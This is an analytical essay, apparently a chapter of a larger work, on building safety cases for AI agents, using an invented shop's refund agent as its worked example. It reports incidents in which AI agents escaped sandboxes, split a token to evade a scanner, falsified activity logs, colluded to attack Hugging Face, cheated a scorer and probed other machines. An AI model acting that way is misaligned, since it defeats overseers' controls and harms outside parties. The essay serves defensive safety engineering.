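Chen and colleagues also gave the verifier's objections to the agent and let it try again, which reduced unsafe runs on another benchmark from 30.2% to 17.2%. Each new attempt began with the computer restored to its original state. The shop could similarly cancel a refund and let its agent try again during the 24 hours that the payment tool holds the refund, but it couldn't take back an email that had already been sent.

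### OpenAI's long-running agents

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a long-running model that had found ways around checks on single actions. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up.

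In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when its program ran. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A rule that looks for a complete token in a single piece of text could not have caught the split token.

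OpenAI responded by training the model further and adding a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, started logging into the same user's other machines, and tried and failed to access other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. People whose work was running on those machines might have rated these cases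 as more serious.

The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that the model does not always repeat a misaligned action when a situation is replayed, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. The situations also came from the failures that prompted the new safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI later restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention after several weeks. It deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

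### Harm from actions left undone

Most monitors look for things the agent should not do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the agent fails to do something that safety requires, called an unfulfilled *obligation*. In one run, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. None of its actions was forbidden, but it stopped once the tests passed, without making the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely.

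Feng and colleagues examined coding runs that produced working programs. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% included a forbidden action. Another AI model assigned these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the ratio may differ for agents doing other kinds of work. Still, a monitor that caught every forbidden action would have missed many of the unsafe runs, because they left an obligation unfulfilled without including a forbidden action.

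The researchers then tested 14 existing models on 240 runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations. The best model found 48.97% of these obligations. Three models built as guards found at most 5.60%, and one of them never reported any. Obligations that arose early in a run were harder to find. Five of the stronger models found an average of 43% when the earliest obligation arose within the last four actions, and 25% when more than 16 actions followed it.

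Feng and colleagues trained their own guard on 40,000 synthetic runs, and it found 57.52%. When they used the guard to remind a coding agent of unfinished obligations, the share of tasks the agent completed both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Simply asking the agent to recheck its work raised the share to 8.1%.

The refund agent must remove the "verified" mark from a conversation once the identity check expires. If it fails to do this on Monday, a monitor will find nothing wrong with Monday's actions, but a friend who replies to the forwarded thread on Tuesday may receive the customer's data. The shop could prevent this with a rule that runs when the agent tries to finish, though such rules can only enforce obligations that somebody has thought of.

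### The verifier tax

A blocked agent may try another route to its goal. Suppose the refund agent makes up to three attempts at each wrong payment, and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94³, or 17%, so about 24 of the 143 wrong payments go out, compared with 9 if the agent tries only once. If the agent repeats the same request, the monitor will probably block it again, and the number stays near 9. If the agent learns from each refusal what triggers a block, the number could exceed 24.

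*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after an action is blocked. It tested the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B in 2,970 runs on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. Each model worked in three arrangements: alone, with a general verifier that checked each action, and with a verifier that also had the company's safety rules. Each model acted as its own verifier. If the verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could revise its proposal.

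Counting violations alone would make an agent that does nothing look perfect. Sah and colleagues therefore also measured the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly without breaking any safety rule:

| Model and domain | Completed, working alone | Completed safely, working alone | Completed, with safety rules | Completed safely, with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
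| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but the safe success rate was below 5% in nearly every setting. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of its airline tasks. In retail, it completed none after a safety block, but there were only three such cases. Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

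Dantas and colleagues list the finding as evidence that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. The table does not support this, because the rate was never lower with a verifier than without one. The models could almost never complete these tasks safely even without a verifier, and blocking their bad actions did not make them more capable.

Most of the violations came from invented identifiers. In one retail run, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop had an account under that name, and the agent used it. Such inventions appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. The verifier had instructions to approve every customer search, since the agent must search before it can confirm anyone's identity. The 94% interception rate therefore probably leaves out most of these inventions. Sah and colleagues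 recommend that ordinary code reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The refund agent's payment token has a similar effect, because the agent cannot invent a valid one.

Blocking did sometimes work as intended. In one case, an airline customer demanded a full refund and insisted that he had booked ten hours earlier, but the booking record was more than a day old. The verifier stopped the agent as it was about to issue the refund. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a human representative.

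The study is a good reason to measure safe success, but its figures are weak evidence of how a stronger agent would behave. Both models are small, and an agent that rarely completes a task will have trouble recovering from a block. A model that verifies its own proposals may also miss errors that come from its own misunderstandings. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and nobody had replicated the figures by the time of their survey.

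Agent-C had better results with a stronger model. It checks an action against the rules while the model is still writing it, and makes the model produce a compliant alternative if the action breaks them. With GPT-5, compliance on retail and airline tasks rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that enforcement need not make an agent less useful if it leads the agent to an acceptable action.

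### False alarms

The shop's monitor also checks nearly a million tasks a year in which the agent does nothing wrong. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of them, the shop gets 10,000 false alarms and 134 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 75 is real. Investigating them at ten minutes each takes about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. If the 1% applies to each step instead, and a task has ten steps, nearly 10% of tasks will raise a false alarm.

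Employees who see 74 false alarms for each real one will probably start approving payments without looking closely. If they approve one in ten of the wrong payments that were flagged, another 13 go out, raising the total from 9 to 22. The shop could block every flagged payment automatically, but then 10,000 legitimate tasks a year would fail. Letting the agent try again would let some of these tasks succeed, but it would also give wrong payments another chance to go through.

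For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in at most about 1 in 7,500 tasks. The shop might get closer to half by having a slower, more careful guard model review the alarms before an employee sees them. If the guard model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 2% of the real ones, about 1 in 5 of the remaining alarms is real. But dismissing that 2% raises the number of wrong payments from 9 to 11, which is over the limit.

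### How monitoring fails

A monitor may detect a harmful action only after the agent has taken it. This matters less for refunds that the payment tool holds for a day than for emails. The shop could let a slow monitor review those refunds during the holding period, but it needs a fast one to check every email before it is sent.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless, as when OpenAI's model split the token. Monitoring the whole trajectory helps only if it contains all the steps. A thief could open ten conversations and ask for one small detail about an order in each. The monitor would have to compare conversations about the same account to detect the pattern.

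The monitor may miss the same things as the agent. If a persuasive story leads the agent to accept an impostor as the customer, a monitor based on a similar model may accept the impostor too. Suppose 90% of the wrong payments come from simple slips, of which the monitor catches 99%, and 10% come from persuasive stories, of which it catches half. It then catches 94% overall. If impostors learn from each other and persuasive stories come to account for half of the 143 attempts, the monitor catches about 75%, and 36 wrong payments go out. A monitor that relies on different evidence, such as the identity service's log, is less likely to fail when the agent does.

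Finally, a correct alarm prevents nothing if nobody acts on it. If the monitor can only send reports, and nobody reads them between Friday evening and Monday morning, a trick can still work 200 times over the weekend. The shop can make the safe response automatic so that it doesn't depend on someone reading the reports promptly. For example, the scaffold could suspend all payments to new accounts after three serious alarms in an hour, until an employee has investigated.

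## Choosing and combining the arguments

With the refund agent's figures filled in, the four ways of supporting a safety claim compare as follows:

| | Exclusion | Design | Formal bound | Run-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to know | What real tasks look like, and how to count events | Every route to the event, and which software controls it | How the surroundings respond to the agent, and how to define the event in logic | Which actions are suspicious, and how many bad ones the monitor misses |
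| What it can show at best | The event occurs in at most about 1 in 100,000 tasks | The event cannot happen by the routes covered | The event is rarer than any affordable test could show | The monitor stops a known share of bad actions |
| Main cost | 300,000 clean test tasks | 9,000 legitimate refunds a year that employees have to handle | Building the world model and finding evidence for its numbers | 10,000 false alarms a year |
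| Typical failure | Real impostors are cleverer than the testers, or the agent recognises the test | Someone overlooks a route or leaves a setting wrong | The proof is correct but the world model is not | The story that fools the agent also fools the monitor |
| What makes it expire | A new model, new instructions or different customers | A new tool, or a model able to get round the software | A change in any rate or behaviour that the world model assumes | A new model, or attackers who learn what triggers the monitor |

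The bottom row gives a good reason to use more than one argument. When the supplier updates the model, the shop has to repeat its tests, but the payment tool still rejects payments without a token.

### Choosing for each event

An agent can cause several kinds of harm, and they may need different arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* repeats an old rule of safety engineering, that a more critical, novel or uncertain system needs a more detailed argument and more evidence. The shop could apply this rule by taking each event through four steps:

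1. Set a limit according to how severe the event is, and work out how many clean tests would support it. If the shop cannot run that many, the main argument has to be a design-based one or a formal bound.
2. Ask whether anyone can undo the event. If so, a slow monitor or an employee can review actions afterwards. If not, the check has to come before the action.
3. Ask whether ordinary code can recognise the event from facts it can trust. If so, engineers can block the event in software and perhaps prove that the block works. If recognising it takes judgement, the shop depends on tests and monitors, and both make mistakes.
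4. Ask what the agent could do if it tried. An agent that can find flaws in software weakens the design-based argument, and one that recognises tests weakens exclusion. The shop then needs checks that the agent cannot influence.

For four of the shop's events, the answers might be:

| Event | Limit | Can the shop undo it? | Can code recognise it? | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to someone who has not passed the identity check | 10 a year, shared with the next row | For 24 hours | Yes | Payment token |
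| One customer's data emailed to a stranger | See above | No | Yes | Order records that stay locked without a token |
| Thousands of customers' data sent out at once | 1 in 100 years | No | Yes | An email tool that accepts one verified address at a time |
| Refund that breaks the shop's policy | 100 a year | For 24 hours | Often not | Tests that employees grade, and a monitor |

The third event shows why severity comes first. Once in 100 years is 1 in 100 million tasks, so the shop would need 300 million clean tests, or 300 years of traffic. A rule in the email tool is a much easier way to support that limit. Testing suits the last event better, because code often can't recognise it and 30,000 clean tests are enough to support a limit of 100 a year.

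If no argument supports the limit, the shop can still give the agent a smaller job, such as drafting emails for an employee to send.

### When arguments cover different hazards

If each argument covers a different cause of the same event, their limits are added together. With the full token design, the identity service's two events a year and the eight allowed for employees reach the limit of 10, so the shop can't add another source of events without reducing one of these.

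Confidence in an overall claim also falls as it depends on more smaller claims. Suppose it depends on five, and the shop's check on each would pass a false claim 5% of the time. The chance of passing at least one false claim could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance to 5%, each check may pass a false claim only 1% of the time. The 3/n rule then becomes about 4.6/n, so each claim needs about 50% more tests to support the same bound.

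Someone must also show that the smaller claims together cover everything that matters. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is a plan for doing this in goal structuring notation. Its top-level ethical argument claims that the benefits, the remaining risks and any constraints on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. One or more arguments about whole systems support it, and each of those rests on arguments about the models inside the system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* points out that a general-purpose model does no harm by itself, because someone must have the motive and the resources to use what it provides.

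The top level can expose problems that a count of events leaves out. One of its claims is that no group bears the risk without any of the benefit. If a thief uses a customer's account, that customer may never have asked for a refund and so gains nothing from faster refunds. The token design also sends 3% of refund customers to a slower queue, and many of them may be elderly people whose relatives write for them. The shop could stay within its limit of 10 without resolving either problem. The paper acknowledges that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements.

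At the system level, the plan starts from hazards. In one example, a satellite uses a neural network to spot wildfires. Its requirements include detecting 95% of active fires in its images and raising no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. False alarms matter because they can send firefighters away from a real fire. A monitor at the refund desk needs both kinds of requirement, since its false alarms harm legitimate customers.

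Lee and colleagues offer *templates*, which are blueprints for whole safety cases, and *patterns*, which are reusable pieces of argument for recurring problems. The four patterns deal with capabilities that developers discover during testing, systems that they can judge only against an existing one, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a threshold. They also sort the parts of a case into categories that deliberately overlap. An argument may, for example, demonstrate something directly, compare the system with another or explain a cause, and the evidence may come from experiments, formal methods, experts or records of use.

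A template would mainly help the shop keep track of its evidence. If the shop labels the code review as formal evidence and the 300,000 tasks as empirical evidence about one model version, it can see what to renew after an update. But a template can't show whether the shop's list of hazards is complete, and a neatly filled-in form may make a weak argument look better than it is.

### Layers against the same event

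Developers can also use several safeguards against the same event, so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. Engineers call this defence in depth.

Lu and Bengio propose an architecture for it. They separate the software that plans and proposes actions from the *harness*, which controls the agent's tools, permissions and network connections. Before an important action, the harness gathers evidence from supervisory models (Scientist AI could be one), ordinary code and independent checks on who or what the action will affect. It then responds as a run-time monitor would, or allows the action with added restrictions.

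Another monitor sits outside this loop. It receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, never queries the agent or writes anywhere the agent can read, and reports to people by a separate route. The agent would find it hard to notice this monitor, let alone influence it. But the monitor cannot block anything itself, so it would usually be too late to stop an email.

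OpenAI has published an example of a developer's own layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds of safeguard: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. The company changes the emphasis as a model moves towards release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document:

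| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers that detect dangerous use, and monitoring |
| Public release | With customers of all kinds | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

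A model has to pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. The move to internal use is difficult because the model gains access to the company's own systems just as it leaves the isolated environment, so the argument for safety depends much more on how the model behaves.

An incident on 20 September 2026 tested two of the layers. An agent in training exploited an error in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards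 after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet.

Here, isolation failed but monitoring worked, which is the purpose of defence in depth. A safety case would need an estimate of how often monitoring works, and one success doesn't provide it, because a breach that no monitor noticed would go unreported. OpenAI does not yet claim to have reached this standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, called safety cases an "aspirational north star".

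### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the shop's first monitor misses 6% of wrong payments and a second misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the monitors err independently, the second misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, and the result is 0.6%. If it misses half of what gets past the first, the result is 3%, five times as high. The second monitor may still miss only 10% overall, so testing each monitor separately would not reveal the difference. At worst, the second monitor misses everything the first one misses and adds no protection.

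The result also depends on what the shop does when the monitors disagree. The next table uses the original agent's 143 attempted wrong payments a year, and assumes that each monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary tasks, independently of the other:

| Rule | Wrong payments missed if errors are independent | Wrong payments missed if the second monitor misses half of what the first misses | False alarms a year |
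|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either monitor objects | 0.6%, or about 1 a year | 3%, or about 4 a year | 19,900 |
| Block only if both object | 15.4%, or about 22 a year | 13%, or about 19 a year | 100 |

Under the second rule, the shop is less safe with two monitors than with the first alone, which let through about 9 wrong payments a year. The same happens when a second monitor only reviews the first one's alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that run before people respond: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. If each layer examines only what the previous one passed on, the later layers can't catch what the first one missed, and they mainly save people's time.

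To measure the overlap, the shop must test the second monitor on cases that the first one missed. With a 6% miss rate, it needs about 1,700 staged attempts to collect 100 such cases. Ordinary business would supply only about nine a year. The shop should also run both monitors on every staged attempt, even after one has flagged it, because otherwise it won't know whether the other would have flagged it too.

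### Why layers fail together

A monitor trained on much the same data as the agent may accept the same excuses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a case that illustrates how an excuse can spread. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Lu and Bengio quote one agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but added: "Peers doing it. We should continue." These agents were not monitors, so the case is only indirect evidence about monitoring, but it suggests that agreement among 700 similar models can be much weaker evidence than agreement among 700 independent ones.

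Layers also fail together if they depend on the same component. The agents worked in separate test sessions without general internet access, so one barrier was meant to keep them apart and another to keep them off the internet. Both barriers depended on a service for installing software packages that every session shared. The agents left messages for each other in this service and later exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet.

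Shared evidence has the same effect. Some of the agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same falsified record. This is a strong argument for Lu and Bengio's separate channel, as long as the channel copies what the computer did and not what the agent reported.

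An AI monitor might even protect the agent it monitors. Lu and Bengio mention research on "peer preservation", in which models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Ordinary code and the identity service's log don't carry this risk.

Lu and Bengio ask for controls that are varied and "partially independent", but they do not estimate the independence of any particular controls. The shop's best pair is probably a payment tool that requires a token and a monitor that reads conversations for signs of fraud. Someone who deceives the agent with a persuasive story still needs a token, and a fault in the identity service doesn't change the conversations the monitor reads. Adding a second language model to read the same conversations would probably help less, even if it came from another supplier.

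### Doubt about the argument itself

All these figures assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make this point about expert estimates of the probability of a disaster in *Probing the Improbable*. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, that probability is suspect. Their test case was the estimated risk of a catastrophe from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

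The shop's figures are less extreme, but the same reasoning changes them a great deal. With the original agent and one monitor that misses 6%, the shop calculates 8.6 wrong payments per million tasks, which is within its limit of 10. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that the argument for this bound is sound. If it is unsound, every impostor might succeed, and impostors send 1 in 1,000 requests. The expected rate is then

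0.95 × 8.6 + 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 58 per million,

nearly six times the limit. The shop would never see 58 events in a typical year. It would see about 9 if the argument is sound and about 1,000 if it is not.

Almost all of the expected harm comes from the 5% of doubt. A perfectly independent second monitor would reduce the 8.6 to 0.9, but the expected rate would still be about 51. Greater confidence in the argument does more:

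| Probability that the argument is sound | Expected events per million tasks |
|---|---|
| 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 19 |
| 99.9% | 10 |

A second argument for the same limit can provide some of that confidence. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 400, and the expected rate falls to about 11. But arguments can share flaws, as monitors can. If both rely on the identity service's log, and there is a 2% chance that the log is badly wrong, the expected rate cannot fall below 28.

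Doubts about an argument's assumptions matter most when the estimated probability is very small. A reader who thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that a Predictor's errors share a cause can't rely on a figure as small as Bengio and colleagues' 1 in 10^20,000.

### Can anyone measure the doubt?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases often make a yes-or-no claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". Developers often cannot make such a claim unequivocally, so readers need to know how confident to be in it. The paper applies Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, in which writers and reviewers search for defeaters, answer those they can, and record the doubts that remain.

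The BIG argument marks points of doubt on the diagram. A black square on a link, called an assurance claim point, refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that link. In the refund case, one square would belong on the link to the list of hazards, and its argument would cover who drew up the list, who reviewed it and how the shop updates it. A critic can use these arguments to find the weakest link, which a single figure of 95% would not show, though both approaches still require judgement.

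One objection is that nobody measured the 95% or the 1 in 1,000, so the 58 is invented too. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk limits for a similar reason. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment that compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. People who must decide what to do, if anything, have nothing better than such estimates to work with.

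This is a good defence of using rough numbers, but it does not make them accurate. The shop can avoid part of the problem by working out how confident it would have to be for the decision to change. If it wants an expected rate of at most 10 events, and the rate would be 1,000 if the argument were unsound, it needs to be about 99.86% confident. It then hardly matters whether the reviewer's true confidence is 90% or 99%, because neither is enough.

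Few people could defend 99.86% confidence in an argument about a new kind of agent, so the shop might do better to limit the damage it would suffer if the argument is wrong. A thousand successful impostors a year is fewer than three a day. If the shop noticed the failure and took the agent offline within 13 days, it would lose about 36 payments instead of 1,000. If employees then handled the requests without paying any impostors, the expected number of payments lost that year would be just under 10, even at 95% confidence.

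## Reviewing the argument and withdrawing it when it fails

The shop can limit its losses to 13 days of payments only if somebody notices that the argument has failed. Somebody is more likely to notice if an outsider has tried to refute the argument before launch and the shop has already decided what would make it withdraw the claim.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had written for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that competent work on it would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the accident.

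Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a documentation task. BAE Systems, which wrote it, left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the reports without reading them, and the ministry's project team, which owned the safety case, accepted the result. None of the three had seriously tried to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous.

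Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the documents "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### What safety engineers would change in AI cases

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only approve a decision already made, and they worry that safety cases for frontier AI could become such documents. They object to arguments that begin only at release, and they also find the hazards poorly defined. Clymer and colleagues, for example, set the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it reaches that threshold, and who decides.

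The argument would rest on a *hazard log*, a list of hazards that the developer maintains throughout the system's life. The developer first tries to eliminate each hazard and, if that is impossible, makes the harm less likely or less severe. It then records the *residual risk*, the risk that remains, which a named risk owner either accepts or pays to reduce further. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may accept the residual risk only when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

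In one example, the hazard is that a model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data is assumed to be too large for developers to remove all the relevant knowledge, so the developer trains the model to refuse such requests. Some still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering, and the owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

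A reviewer can use this record to see who accepted which risk and why. For instance, the shop's head of customer service might own the risk that employees pay impostors. The method is less helpful for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and they suggest that the "reasonably practicable" rule eases this problem. But that rule compares costs with benefits, so it gives no usable answer when the benefit is infinite.

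Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has objected more broadly that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. A good safety case does this, but the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had the same instructions and did not produce a good one.

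### How to review an argument

A reviewer of the refund agent's safety case could start by looking for the assumption that carries the most weight. For each assumption, the reviewer estimates how many more events the shop would have if it were false, and how likely that is. With invented figures for the full token design, which allows two events a year from the identity service and eight from employees, the result might be:

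| Assumption | Extra events a year if false | Chance that it is false | Expected extra events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live payment tool checks tokens | 25 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Order records stay locked without a token | 13 | 5% | 0.7 |
| The identity service stops nearly all impostors | 990 | 1% | 10 |
| Employees pay at most 8 of 1,000 impostors, not 50 | 42 | 30% | 13 |

A failure of the identity service would be by far the worst, but the assumption about employees matters slightly more because nobody has tested it. The shop can test it easily by sending employees 375 staged impostors. If the employees pay none of them, the shop can be 95% confident that they pay at most 8 in 1,000 impostors.

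The reviewer then asks what evidence would show each assumption to be false, and whether anyone is looking for it. A test payment that goes through without a token would disprove the assumption about the payment tool. The assumption about the identity service is harder to check, because a thief with a genuine token looks like a customer in every log. The shop might learn of the theft only when the real customer complains weeks later, so this assumption deserves more attention than its 1% alone would justify.

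Two people can look for missing hazards by each writing a list without seeing the other's. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's hazards, so a rough guess is that their 15 are half of all hazards, which makes 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher because people tend to overlook the same hazards. Reports of incidents elsewhere can reveal some of the hazards that both people missed.

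The reviewer should also find out who gathered the evidence. If the team that wants to launch the agent also ran its trials, the reviewer needs the original logs and the number of abandoned attempts, and should repeat a sample of the trials. The payment tool's records are better evidence than anything the agent can write or edit.

Before launch, the shop has to fix the signs that will suspend the claim. One counterexample is enough for a premise that should always hold. If a single test payment goes through without a token, the scaffold should stop all payments. For a rate, the shop needs a threshold, such as four events in a calendar month:

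| True number of events a year | Chance of suspension in a given month |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 100 | 97% |

This threshold would catch a serious failure within weeks and cause a needless suspension about once in eight years. But the number of events could double without triggering a suspension for most of a year, so the shop should also review the yearly total. During a suspension, employees take over the payments until someone has repaired the argument. The shop should choose the threshold in advance, because after a bad month its managers would probably find reasons to treat those four events as exceptional.

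### Premises that failed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are useful for testing this procedure, because each of them contradicted something that people had relied on:

| Incident | Premise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Each agent works separately | About 1,200 agents communicated |
| | The test environment is isolated from the internet | Agents reached the internet and attacked another company |
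| | Staff will act on warnings | Staff saw signs in May, but the broader investigation began in July |
| Claude models in cybersecurity tests | The targets are simulated | Some of the targets belonged to real organisations |
| AISI's test of a Claude model | Testers will notice quickly if the agent affects outsiders | It dealt with real people before anyone detected this |
| The gym booking | Users can cancel only their own reservations | The agent cancelled a stranger's |

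*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines the first incident. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their activity records and reject dishonest solutions, but it never made such a check.

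The failure to act on warnings was perhaps the easiest to prevent. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May but did not recognise the wider risk. In early July, the agents used a shared service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board, but the agents created another. Security monitoring led to a broader investigation only on 19 July, after the attack. If a safety case had included the premise that the agents were separate, and had required testing to stop when anyone saw evidence against it, the May observation would have been enough to stop the testing.

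Such a rule has to be clear enough that people can agree on when it applies. The journalist Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the attack may have put OpenAI's models in a risk category where the company's policy required it to pause development. OpenAI paused some training in August. By then it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

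Anthropic first disclosed three incidents involving its Claude models in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' internet access to a configuration error in another company's test environment. A longer Anthropic assessment in September also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes the September assessment as contradicting the July explanation, but both causes could have contributed, in which case correcting the configuration would remove only one of them.

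The gym's customer had probably never thought about the premises he relied on, and few people would write a safety case for a personal assistant. But the company behind the booking system could have used a single request to test whether one user could cancel another's reservation. The shop's reviewer can likewise ask whether the refund agent can use any operation that the employees' own screens do not offer.

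### How far to trust an investigation

A reviewer who relies on an incident report also has to ask who gathered its evidence. For example, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

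OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 in free computing credits. Concern that a report like this might discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of METR's decisions about the text. METR stands by its conclusions and credits OpenAI with inviting the team back twice to fill gaps in the data.

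One reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that companies should give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for investigations that also establish the root causes and whether the developer's planned fixes address them. METR's August report is good evidence that the premise of separate agents failed, but it does not show that OpenAI has repaired the premise.

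Anthropic's search for its own incidents had a different weakness, because nobody had checked that the first search covered every relevant transcript. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three genuine cases, but they missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered this set while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

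### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The guidelines apply before a model reaches customers, since an agent in training can already do harm. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the process works as follows:

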